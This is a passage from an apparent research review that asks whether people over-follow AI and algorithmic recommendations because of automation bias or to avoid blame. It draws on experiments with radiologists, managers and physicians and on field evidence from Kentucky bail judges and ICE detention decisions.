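They would also need to rule out greater attention. A person who pays more attention gets better at telling good advice from bad, whereas a person who loses her fear of blame should override more of both. Guo and colleagues offer a way to measure the difference. Suppose a radiologist and an AI disagree about 100 scans. The AI is right about 60 of them, and a careful enough reader could tell which. The radiologist follows the AI on 80 scans, 50 where it is right and 30 where it is wrong. She makes 40 errors, because she follows bad advice 30 times and rejects good advice 10 times. If she had still followed the AI 80 times but included all 60 scans where it was right, she would have made only 20 errors.

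Following the AI too often therefore accounts for 20 errors, which Guo and colleagues would count as reliance loss. The other 20 come from following it on the wrong scans, which they call discrimination loss. More attention should mainly reduce discrimination loss, while removing a penalty should mainly reduce reliance loss if the radiologist was deferring defensively. Overtrust also causes reliance loss, so researchers cannot identify the cause from this calculation unless they also change the penalty.

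### Recommendations without new information

A recommendation usually gives a decision-maker both information and protection from blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) examines a case in which judges already had most of the information. Before June 2011, bail judges in Kentucky could hear whether a scoring tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new law then recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate, while the tool stayed the same. Judges became more lenient, as we would expect if recommendations reduce the blame a judge faces for a visible mistake. If recommendations mattered only because they inform judges, the law should have changed nothing.

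The law also required judges to consider the ratings, so some judges may have been hearing them for the first time. Albright therefore looked separately at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Any judge would have known that these defendants were low-risk, but judges became more lenient towards them too.

This makes new information an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out automation bias. An overtrusting judge could count the same evidence twice, once as a rating and again as a recommendation. The law also showed judges what the legislature wanted. It recommended release without money bail in 90% of cases, although judges had previously granted it in only 32%. Some judges may have complied out of respect for the legislature, or because the law persuaded them that needless detention was worse than they had thought.

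### Changing what people know about accuracy

If researchers show the overtrusting judge that the recommendation deserves only half the weight he gives it, his estimate should fall to 14.8%, and we would expect him to release the defendant. The defensive judge already knows this, so we would expect him to detain the defendant anyway.

However, a defensive person will respond to accuracy figures that are new to him. If the defensive judge learned that the recommendation was worthless, his estimate would fall back to 8%, below even his lowered threshold of 10%, and he would release the defendant. Researchers therefore need to know what people believe about the system before correcting those beliefs.

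Accuracy figures can also change how much blame a radiologist faces for overriding an AI. In Bernstein and colleagues' experiment, jurors were more forgiving of a radiologist who had overridden an AI when they knew how often it raised false alarms. A radiologist who knows that a jury will hear the same figures may override the AI more for that reason alone. Researchers could give the figures to all the radiologists but tell only some of them that their reviewers will also see the figures. If only that group changes its behaviour, the likely cause is fear of blame.

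Experiments that vary blame can have the opposite problem. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked experienced managers to forecast sales with advice from a human expert or an AI. They varied whether the managers could plausibly blame the adviser for a bad forecast. Their examples of advisers a manager could blame are respected experts and sophisticated AIs with good track records, because the manager's superiors would take such advice seriously. But a good track record is also a reason to believe the advice, so managers who gave it more weight may have wanted either a scapegoat or a better forecast.

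### What people looked at

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest planting errors for people to find and tracking whether they check an AI's answers, for instance by opening its sources. Software could also record whether a radiologist enlarged the image of a nodule before agreeing that it was benign. If she never looked closely, she probably had no specific doubts about it. If she did look, she may have deferred defensively, but she may also have seen the spiky edges and decided that the AI knew better, which would be strong automation bias. The record is therefore better evidence of weak automation bias than of defensive deference. It is less reliable if radiologists know about it, since one who expects an audit may enlarge the image just to have that recorded.

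### Visible and hidden errors

In Albright's model, a recommendation to release makes it less damaging for the judge to release someone who then commits a crime. Everyone can see that mistake, whereas a needless detention stays hidden. A bank could use this difference to test the two explanations, because it usually doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid a loan. It could randomly select half of its applications, tell its loan officers in advance which ones, and use credit records to follow up the rejected applicants in that half. Officers who wanted protection from blame would be more likely to follow the AI's recommendations to reject in the half with follow-up. Officers who overtrusted the AI would at first follow it equally in both halves. Later they might follow it less in the half with follow-up, because only there would they see which rejections were mistaken.

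Comparing different kinds of error without such an experiment is more likely to mislead, because visible errors are often also more harmful. A doctor may follow advice to order a scan because a missed cancer is worse than a needless scan, not because she fears being blamed for missing it.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the direction of an error and its source independently. Education experts reviewed identical student work with a wrong score that was either too harsh or too lenient, and the researchers attributed the score to either a person or an AI. Researchers could extend this design to test the effect of blame by making some of the experts answer for complaints. Students often complain about harsh marks but rarely about generous ones, so defensive experts should treat the two differently.

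### Motives that people hide or do not notice

Interviews are a weak test because people may not admit to defensive motives. A doctor who suspected cancer but sent the patient home, for example, is safer saying that she trusted the AI. Researchers can ask indirectly by giving half of a group a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus "I have followed AI advice I thought was wrong to avoid blame". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30% of the group have probably followed advice they thought was wrong to avoid blame. The method protects people who know their motive, but it cannot detect motives that people do not recognise in themselves.

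Fear of blame may also change what people believe. A judge who would be in trouble for releasing a defendant may persuade himself that the man is dangerous. His private estimate of the risk would then be too high, and he would look like someone who overtrusts the algorithm. Researchers could detect this by randomly varying the penalty before asking for estimates. If a larger penalty moves people's private estimates closer to the advice even when the advice is wrong, fear of blame is probably affecting their beliefs. If the penalty only makes people pay more attention, their estimates should move closer to the truth instead.

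### Other reasons to follow advice

Someone with justified trust in a system will follow it in private and in public, whatever the penalty, just like someone with automation bias. We can tell the two apart only by comparing their decisions with the best ones they could have made from the available information. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A judge who follows the algorithm despite his doubts may therefore do so because he knows his own judgment is less reliable.

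People may also follow advice to save effort. Researchers can test this by making the evidence easier to check, for example by showing an enlarged image of the nodule beside the recommendation. If the errors disappear, the person had probably not been checking. A defensive radiologist would still make the same errors, because she had already seen the evidence. Not checking could be automation bias or a sensible use of time, depending on how much harm an error could do.

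Some software selects the recommended option in advance, and people may leave it selected because doing so takes no action. To exclude this cause, researchers can show the same advice with nothing selected, so that everyone has to choose. Overreliance caused by automation bias or defensive deference should persist. In Kentucky, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words on the phone, such as "flight risk", so the effort of overriding probably explains little there.

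Employers sometimes order staff to follow a system, or penalise every override. McLaughlin and Spiess's model suggests a test for this. A person who fears blame only for mistakes will override advice she is certain is wrong, whereas someone who is penalised for every override may follow it even then. Researchers could therefore include a few cases with absurd advice. If people follow it but privately say it is wrong, they are probably obeying a rule or avoiding a penalty that does not depend on the outcome.

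### When both causes lie behind one error

Fear of blame can also lead a person to stop checking. In the earlier example of a worker whose system was wrong 18% of the time, acting on wrong advice lost her ten points, so a check saved her 1.8 points on average and took one point of effort. Suppose her employer now deducts five points for every override. Finding an error then saves her only five points, so a check saves 0.9 points on average, which is less than the effort it takes. She would still override any error she happened to notice, but she no longer has a reason to look for one.

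Suppose a worker stopped checking an AI's advice because of a penalty, and she now trusts the advice. Most of the tests would classify her errors as automation bias, because she did not look at the contrary evidence and her private estimates show confidence in the advice. She has no doubts to suppress, so by definition she is not deferring defensively. Removing the penalty should reveal that it was the reason she stopped checking, but only if the study lasts long enough for her to start again. A short experiment might find no effect.

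When an error needs both fear of blame and a failure to check, there may be no answer to which one was responsible. Suppose that removing the penalty would prevent 70 of every 100 errors, and that making the contrary evidence impossible to overlook would prevent 60. At least 30 of the errors then needed both causes. Researchers who varied only the penalty would attribute 70% of the errors to fear of blame, and researchers who varied only the display would attribute 60% to a failure to check. Both would be correct, but they would have to vary the penalty and the display together to measure how much the two causes overlap.

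## What happens in experiments that change who answers for an error?

Making people answer for their decisions could both reduce automation bias and increase defensive deference. Some experimenters have made people answer for their accuracy, and others have given them an excuse for following advice.

### Accountability in flight simulators

Psychologists began to test accountability as a remedy for automation bias in the 1990s. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) studied two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less prone to it.

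*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) describes a later flight experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000. Participants had to justify their strategies and results. This accountability reduced both omission and commission errors and improved overall task performance.

The design of such flight tasks helps explain why accountability worked. In Skitka's earlier version, for example, the gauges and the map were always right, so anyone who expected questions afterwards could prepare by checking the gauges. Following the aid therefore offered little protection from blame.

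The 2000 experiment is therefore good evidence that automation bias causes errors. Participants could always have found the right answer, and they did so more often once they had a reason to make the effort. The experiment provides little evidence about defensive deference, because participants had nothing to gain by following advice they doubted.

Accountability also helped in a simulated combat task, in which 52 students identified friends and enemies with an automated aid (*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*). The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but only if they were not accountable. The accountable students may have followed the poor advice less or searched the display more carefully.

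Professional pilots reacted differently in *Automation bias*, the study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues that gave automation bias its standard description. Making some of the pilots accountable for how they flew a simulated aircraft did not significantly affect their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

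Pilots already answer to their airlines and to regulators, so an experimenter's demand may have added little. Students aren't used to answering to others in this way, so they had more room to improve. The result for felt accountability is only a correlation, which the researchers found when they looked through the data afterwards. A conscientious pilot may check her instruments and also feel accountable, without the feeling causing the checking. Burdick and colleagues' finding may have the same weakness, since it also concerns people who felt accountable.

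Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots describing their decisions often remembered cues that had not been there. A pilot who followed a false engine fire warning might sincerely recall that a second instrument had confirmed it. Expecting to explain a decision can make people more careful, but their explanations are unreliable evidence of what they checked.

Feelings of accountability are also hard to measure. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and the rest believed nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts of resources with the partner and ended with different scores, but they did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Feeling prepared may have been a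 poor measure of accountability, because expecting an interview can make a person feel less prepared for it.

### Answering for results, for reasons or to a particular audience

Participants in the 2000 flight experiment had to justify both their strategies (process accountability) and their results (outcome accountability), so the experiment can't show which of the two reduced their errors. The distinction hardly matters in a flight simulator, because reading the gauges is both the best method and a sure way to the right answer.

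Whether people answer for their reasoning or their results matters more when a good decision can turn out badly. Psychologists have often warned that outcome accountability leads to worse judgments. A person who has to explain her reasoning has an incentive to examine more of the evidence, whereas someone who answers only for results may be punished for bad luck and may look for the choice that is easiest to defend.

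Making people answer for their results can still work well in some conditions. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, organisers randomly assigned people to answer for their results, their methods, both or neither. Those who answered for their results forecast more accurately than those who answered for their methods, and the gap grew over time. But answering for methods encouraged forecasters to share knowledge that made observers more accurate.

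A forecaster in a tournament receives a score for every question, so luck tends to even out and every type of error is counted. A radiologist may learn about a missed cancer only years later and may never find out that a scan was unnecessary. If she were held accountable for results, she would answer only for the few errors that are discovered, which would give her less reason to be accurate overall and more reason to avoid those particular errors.

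The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before they decide and don't know what their audience thinks. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify their position to someone who disagreed either thought about it in a more complex way or shifted their views. A radiologist whose head of department chose the AI system probably knows which answer her audience prefers. More accountability could make her agree with the AI more often without making her think harder about the scan.

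Two experiments that Aschauer and colleagues cite are consistent with this. Stout and colleagues found that people who expected to justify their travel arrangements preferred to leave them to a software agent. Fildes and Goodwin found that forecasters who had to explain their adjustments to a forecast in writing made fewer and smaller ones. This process accountability applied only to people who departed from the recommendation, as it does in the worried radiologist's department. The forecasts did not necessarily get worse, because forecasters often adjust them out of optimism or in response to random fluctuations.

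People may also choose an algorithm because it will look impartial to others. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023) asked people to imagine that they owned a house and to estimate its value. They then saw an estimate from either a property website's algorithm or an estate agent, and could revise their own. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell, while others had to report it on a business loan application, so they could expect someone to scrutinise it.

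When participants had no information about the adviser's accuracy, those who had to report the value gave the algorithm's estimate more weight than those deciding whether to sell did. In another experiment, everyone had to report the value, but some aimed to be objective and others to be accurate. Those who aimed to be objective had a stronger preference for the algorithm over the estate agent. Aghazadeh and colleagues conclude that people value algorithms when they want to appear objective.

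The algorithm lost some of this appeal when participants saw that its accuracy was high but imperfect. A high accuracy rate made participants deciding whether to sell rely more on either adviser. Among those who had to report the value, it increased reliance on the estate agent much more than reliance on the algorithm, perhaps because they expected a critical reader to notice the algorithm's errors.

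This experiment shows that the prospect of scrutiny can change how people use advice, but it doesn't show that anyone followed advice they thought was wrong. The two tasks also differed in ways other than accountability. For example, a loan applicant may want a high valuation, and someone trying to be objective may sincerely believe that an algorithm is less biased than they are.

### Managers with an excuse

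Aschauer and colleagues came closer to testing defensive deference directly. They asked 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland to imagine running a business that sells walking aids. Each manager received a sales forecast from a human marketing expert or an AI and could adjust it before deciding how many walkers to produce. Everyone received the same forecast, which was poor because its method was unsuitable for sales that grow every year.

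Managers whose final forecast missed actual sales by more than 10% had to write a justification of at least 200 characters, and the instructions said the board would question their competence. In half of the experimental conditions, managers who left the adviser's forecast unchanged were excused from justifying it, however wrong the forecast was.

The adviser's track record can't explain the effect of the excuse, because every manager saw the same past forecasts. On average, the managers adjusted the forecast by the following amounts:

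| Adviser | Without the excuse | With the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% (43 managers) | 2.76% (23 managers) |
| AI | 5.18% (44 managers) | 5.99% (33 managers) |

With a human expert, managers who had the excuse adjusted the forecast about half as much as those without it. Their final forecasts missed actual sales by 18.4%, compared with 17.0% for the other managers, although that difference could be due to chance. Managers seem to have known that adjusting helped, since those who made larger adjustments expected their forecasts to be more accurate. This fits defensive deference well, because people stayed closer to a poor forecast when doing so protected them.

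With an AI, the excuse did not make managers adjust less, even though it made them feel less responsible for the result, as it did with a human expert. They had no reason to think the AI was a worse forecaster, and they rated the two advisers as equally competent and trustworthy.

Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than a machine. In support of this, among managers who had the excuse, those who saw the AI as socially competent adjusted its forecast by 4.48%, while the others adjusted it by 6.85%. The researchers measured social competence by how comfortable managers felt interacting with the adviser. But under the rules, managers had the same excuse with either adviser, so they did not need to convince anyone that the AI was to blame. If the explanation is right, managers were following habits from their real jobs.

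The evidence for a difference between the two advisers is also weak. The p-value for the interaction between the excuse and the type of adviser was 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and the p-value for the additional effect of social competence was 0.071. Only 23 managers had both a human expert and the excuse, so a few unusual answers could have changed the result.

The groups may not have been fully comparable either. Aschauer and colleagues started with 225 managers and excluded everyone who got a comprehension question wrong. That left 56 managers in the groups with the excuse and 87 in the groups without it. If the original groups were about equal in size, managers with the excuse failed the questions more often, perhaps because they had an extra rule to understand. Those who passed may have been unusually attentive, and so more likely to notice how the excuse could help them.

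Some managers may have wanted to avoid writing 200 characters. Aschauer and colleagues reply that such managers would have used the excuse with an AI too. That is reasonable if the difference between the advisers is real, but the evidence for that difference is weak. The penalty was also mild. Managers could earn between €1.25 and €1.92 in total, and none risked a job or a reputation. A stronger threat might have led them to use the AI as an excuse as well.

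### Telling people that they are responsible

Reminding people that the final decision is theirs may do little to make them check an AI's advice. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to select job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Some received general information about the system, some also learned that it could make errors, and others learned that they were responsible for the decision. The warning about errors made people check the applicants' information more thoroughly, but the reminder of responsibility did not. People who checked more thoroughly also tended to select more suitable applicants.

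This favours automation bias as the explanation for careless selection, because changing what people believed about the system was enough to make them check more.

The reminder may have failed because it stressed responsibility rather than accountability. Wilkins defines responsibility as an obligation and accountability as being ready to explain oneself to someone. The people in the 2000 flight experiment had to justify their decisions. By contrast, people probably know already that they are responsible, and a reminder of this does not by itself mean that anyone will ask them about a particular applicant.

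Physicians reacted similarly in a randomised trial from 2025 and 2026. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) gave licensed physicians ten written cases from a Chinese medical exam. For each case, the physician made a diagnosis, saw advice from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and could then change the diagnosis if the advice differed. The trial compared four groups of 24 physicians, after excluding nine people who failed attention checks.

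One group received no instructions about responsibility. A second read that physicians were fully responsible for the diagnosis, and a third read that physicians shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers. The fourth group received reminders of their accountability when they disagreed with the AI. Physicians rated their confidence in each diagnosis, and Liu and Wu measured the gap between this confidence and the physicians' accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

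| Division of responsibility | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminders during disagreements | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Full responsibility made no significant difference, probably because physicians already assume they are responsible for their diagnoses. The reminders during disagreements significantly improved accuracy and confidence. Shared responsibility made physicians' confidence much less accurate and seems to have made their diagnoses worse, although the evidence for the second effect is weaker (p = 0.07).

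Liu and Wu counted how often physicians agreed with the AI and how often they changed their diagnosis, but they combined cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. Because they did not separately report how often physicians followed wrong advice, the trial doesn't measure overreliance directly.

Physicians who shared responsibility and those who received reminders agreed with the AI at similar rates and changed their diagnoses at similar rates, and both rates were higher than in the other two groups. All four groups had been about equally accurate before they saw the advice. The 22-point difference in final accuracy between the shared-responsibility and reminder groups therefore probably arose because the reminder group was better at choosing when to change a diagnosis. In Guo and colleagues' terms, this looks more like discrimination loss than reliance loss, which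 suggests that the reminders made physicians pay more attention.

The confidence ratings are also evidence against defensive deference. A physician who adopts a diagnosis she doubts should report low confidence in it. The physicians who shared responsibility were right only half the time, and the large gap between their confidence and their accuracy suggests most were far too confident. They seem to have believed their wrong answers. They also reported less mental effort, but so did the more accurate group that received reminders.

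Liu and Wu suggest that shared responsibility may have led physicians to leave part of the thinking to the AI, but they did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. The groups were small, so the true benefit of the reminders could be from about 4 to 21 percentage points. Because the patients were fictional, following the AI gave physicians no protection from a lawsuit or a complaint.

### When evaluators know the result

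If people use an algorithm to protect themselves from blame, they should use it more when others will judge them by the result. Ismagilova and Ploner (2025) tested this in *Ain't blaming you*. One participant made a risky investment on behalf of another, alone or with an algorithm. The person whose money was at stake then rewarded or penalised the investor, either before or after the outcome was known.

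Investors used the algorithm about equally often in both versions and took about as much risk. The outcome strongly influenced evaluators who knew it, whether the investor had chosen alone or left the choice to the algorithm. If using the algorithm did not protect investors from blame for a loss, they had no reason to use it more when evaluators would know the result, so the similar usage does not count against defensive deference.

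People may also fail to use protection that exists, as in the puzzle experiment by Feier and colleagues. Participants seemed to choose whichever option was best for the person whose pay was at stake, and they may not have expected more lenient treatment for using a machine. Aschauer and colleagues, in contrast, told managers about the excuse in advance. An experiment on defensive deference needs to establish what protection people expect, because only expected protection can affect their decision.

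### Delegating a moral choice

Some people hand over decisions even when nobody else will judge them. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, offered participants a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven children. Participants could choose for themselves or delegate the decision without learning the outcome. Some could delegate to an AI, and the rest to another person.

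In the first experiment, with 800 people, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and about 7% when it was a person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Participants received no details about how the AI would choose, so a known record of good decisions can't explain their preference for it.

Hüholt and Szech then varied how much responsibility people faced. In the second experiment, the donation was hypothetical for half of the participants. The other half knew that the experimenters would pay out one in ten donations. Real consequences raised delegation to the AI from 25.9% to 29.7% but reduced delegation to another person from 20.7% to 15.9%. People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, especially if they delegated to an AI.

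Participants who could delegate to an AI also rated AI's ability to make such decisions more highly than those who could delegate only to another person. Their average rating was 2.81 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.63 when it was hypothetical, compared with 2.47 in both cases for the other group. Because Hüholt and Szech assigned people to these conditions at random, the difference is unlikely to reflect participants' existing opinions. It was small, but it suggests that some people persuaded themselves that the AI was capable because this made it easier to hand over the decision.

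The reasons people gave for delegating in the first experiment are consistent with this. Of those who delegated to an AI, 44% said it would make a better decision, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of those who delegated to another person, the figures were 4% and 44%. These percentages are based on fewer than 100 people in total. They could mean that people sincerely trusted the AI more, or that belief in its ability gave them a more respectable reason to avoid the choice.

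This experiment doesn't fit either explanation neatly. Nobody could punish participants for their choice, so they were avoiding the discomfort of feeling responsible rather than blame from others. The donation decision also had no objectively correct answer, so delegating it was not necessarily a mistake. But the results show how wanting to escape responsibility can lead to greater trust.

### Why accountability can increase or reduce deference

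A small change in the rules can reverse the effect of accountability, as we can see from the earlier example of a worker, which used invented numbers. When the advice was wrong 6% of the time, checking it took one point of effort and saved the worker only 0.6 points on average, so she did not check.

Suppose she also faces some cases that can't be checked any further. In one of them, she is 60% sure that the advice is wrong. She would lose ten points for overriding good advice, the same as for following bad advice. On average, she would lose six points by following the advice and four by overriding it, so she overrides it.

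Her employer could make her more accountable by taking away another ten points for every wrong decision. A check then saves her 1.2 points, so she starts checking. In the uncertain case, both options now cost twice as much, and she still overrides the advice. But suppose the employer excuses her from the extra penalty whenever she has followed the advice:

| Rule | Value of a check | Cost of following in the uncertain case | Cost of overriding | Her behaviour |
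|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra penalty | 0.6 | 6 | 4 | Does not check; overrides |
| Extra penalty for every error | 1.2 | 12 | 8 | Checks; overrides |
| Extra penalty unless she followed the advice | 0.6 | 6 | 8 | Does not check; follows |

With the excuse, she has no more reason to check than before, and she now follows advice she thinks is probably wrong. She would override it only if she were more than two-thirds sure it was wrong. By making her accountable for some of her errors, her employer has caused defensive deference without reducing automation bias.

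The flight simulator experiments resembled the second rule, because participants had no good excuse for following wrong advice. Accountability reduced their errors, as we would expect if the errors came from not checking. The excuse in Aschauer and colleagues' experiment resembled the third rule, and with a human expert it had the effect that defensive deference predicts. The managers did not respond the same way to an AI, so the experiment is better evidence that professionals defer defensively to people than that they defer defensively to AI.

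## What do judges, doctors and other professionals do in practice?

The managers in Aschauer and colleagues' experiment ran an imaginary business and risked almost nothing, whereas decisions by judges, officials and doctors can lead to a death or a lost career. Court records show how some of them responded to recommendations, and interviews provide their reasons.

### Bail in Kentucky

The strongest field evidence comes from the Kentucky bail reform that Albright studied. In 2011, pretrial officers, who work for the courts, scored people booked into Kentucky's jails on 12 yes-or-no questions. For example, a pending case added seven points, and having no confirmed local address added two. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours, an officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The officer could mention the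 risk level but not the score. The judge then took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail.

The reform law took effect on June 8, 2011. It recommended release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk.

Since judges could already hear the risk levels, a recommendation that only informed them should have changed nothing. Albright contrasts this with a model in which judges care about blame. Let *p*<sub>m</sub> be the probability that a defendant released without money bail will miss court or face a new arrest, and *C*<sub>m</sub> the cost to the judge if that happens. Let *p*<sub>d</sub> be the probability that money bail would keep the defendant in jail, and *C*<sub>d</sub> the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge requires money when

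*p*<sub>m</sub>*C*<sub>m</sub> > *p*<sub>d</sub>*C*<sub>d</sub>.

The model includes no blame for the judge when a defendant posts bail and then commits a crime, because the judge's strictness looks right in hindsight.

As an invented example, suppose money bail keeps half of defendants in jail, and the judge's penalty is 1 for jailing someone and 4 for a lenient decision that goes wrong. The judge then requires money bail for anyone whose risk is above 12.5%. If some of the blame shifts to the recommendation and the penalty for a lenient mistake falls to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20%. If this account is right, judges should have become more lenient with low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and treated high-risk defendants as before.

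### What changed after the law

Albright compared about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Under the same law, police were to issue citations for many minor offences instead of arresting people, so she left those offences out.

Before the law, judges released 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points, or 50%, compared with the change among high-risk defendants. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants who scored 14 or more, judges decided much as they had before.

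Low-risk and high-risk defendants differ in many ways, so Albright also compared people just on either side of the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points received a recommendation of leniency and one with 14 did not, although their risk was nearly the same. They also differed in two other respects. Judges heard "moderate" for one and "high" for the other, and people with 14 points were more likely to have a previous felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law too, so she subtracted the earlier gap in leniency from the later one:

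| Gap in release without money bail | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Between moderate and high risk | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Between low and moderate risk | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

The gap between moderate and high risk grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges had released without money bail only 16% of defendants with 14 points, so the increase equals about 40% of that rate.

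Part of the effect may come from the risk levels, which officers did not have to mention before the law. Albright gauges how much this mattered from the gap between low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, who received the same recommendation. If every judge had heard the levels all along, that gap should have stayed the same. It was 80% as large before the law as afterwards, so Albright infers that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20%, the estimated effect of the recommendation itself is between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off.

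The lower figure is uncertain because it relies on the 80% estimate, which is based on fewer than three months of data from before the law. If judges had used the levels in only half of cases, the same calculation would be consistent with the recommendation having no effect near the cut-off.

The results for clearly low-risk defendants, who had minor charges and no risk factors, are therefore more important. These defendants accounted for about 7% of cases, and their rate of release without money bail rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66%.

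### Why did the judges become more lenient?

Albright thinks the recommendation protected judges from blame. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," she says in McKay (2025), *Who decides?*, an article from the Minneapolis Fed. Her paper cites a report that judges in New York City routinely said in court after a bail reform that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. It also cites a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

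In Kentucky, the legislature may have protected judges from blame more than the algorithm did. In Ozer and colleagues' experiment, people did not blame a judge any less when an algorithm alone had recommended leniency.

The judges may also have had other reasons. They heard the word "moderate" but not the probability it stood for. A judge who took it to mean a 40% chance of trouble could reasonably have lowered that estimate after learning that the legislature wanted such people released. This explanation is weaker for first-time defendants with minor charges, whose low risk was obvious.

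If the law had persuaded judges that money bail does more harm than they had thought, they should also have become more lenient with high-risk defendants, but they did not.

Obedience to the legislature is harder to rule out as an explanation. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median Kentucky judge released only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, going against the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. But a judge could still have followed the law out of duty in doubtful cases and departed from it when sure of the answer.

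The same goes for defaults and effort. Overriding the recommendation was easy, but a judge with no strong view and another call waiting may still have followed it.

Comparing the effect across defendants gives a rough test of these explanations. Cover matters more when trouble is likely. In the example with invented numbers, the recommendation saves the judge 0.45 on average for a defendant with a 30% risk, but only 0.075 for one with a 5% risk. Duty and effort should matter about equally for both. Albright found that leniency rose by 14.8 points for defendants with a score of 0 and by 10.1 points for those with a score of 13. The increase was no smaller where judges had the least to fear, which fits duty or a default somewhat better than cover. But the increase also depends on how many defendants in each group were close calls.

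The plainly low-risk cases are the best ones for ruling out new information as the explanation, but they are also the ones in which a judge least needs protection from blame. The Kentucky data are therefore convincing evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without telling judges much about the defendant, but only weak evidence that fear of blame is the reason.

### How the effect faded

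The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the same reform over a longer period. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but that more than half of this increase had disappeared by early 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said.

If the recommendation gave judges lasting protection from blame, it is unclear why they stopped using it. Some may have released a defendant on the law's advice, faced criticism anyway and concluded that it protected them less than they had hoped. But we would also expect their use of it to fade if they had complied with a new policy only while officials were paying attention to it. Esthappan (2024), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, attributes the decline to waning support from the court bureaucracy. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in July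 2013, so the data from later years do not come from the same system.

The reform affected who had to pay bail more than who stayed in jail. The release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society, and it would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. Many of the people judges released without money bail would probably have paid it and gone home anyway. The American Judges Association's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2017), which summarises Stevenson's study, reports that missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

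Cover from blame usually seems likely to make people too cautious, but in Kentucky it would have made judges less cautious. The legislature believed that judges were jailing too many people. If it was right, a judge who followed the recommendation only for self-protection made a better decision for a bad reason. That judge deferred defensively but did not overrely on the recommendation, because nothing known about the defendant justified an override. If the legislature was wrong, that deference caused some of the extra missed court dates and crimes. We cannot tell from the release figures alone whether the legislature was right.

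### Immigration officers who lost a recommendation

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) made nearly the opposite change in 2017, when it altered its risk-assessment tool so that the tool never recommended release. Previously, the tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) found that release fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5% after the change.

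Before the change, an officer who released someone could cite the tool's recommendation to justify the decision. Afterwards the officer had to act without its support, so losing this protection from blame would explain the drop. However, Albright points out that the tool's predictions changed at the same time as its recommendations, so some officers may have believed that the people they were assessing were riskier.

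Obedience is an even more likely explanation here than in Kentucky. ICE officers work under supervisors, and Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule officers who released someone against the tool's advice. An officer who expects to be overruled has little reason to attempt such a release, whatever the officer believes and whoever would get the blame. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, got access to the tool's algorithm and concluded that political preferences shaped it more than any measurement of risk did. Officers who understood this may have read the missing release option as an order.

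A study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl avoids the problem of a new policy by using mistakes that officials had made in calculating recommended sentences. When a mistake made the recommendation too high or too low, the actual sentence tended to move in the same direction, so judges were following errors that no legislature had intended. They may never have checked the arithmetic, which would be automation bias, or they may have noticed that the figure looked odd and preferred to stay close to it.

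### Judges who override algorithms

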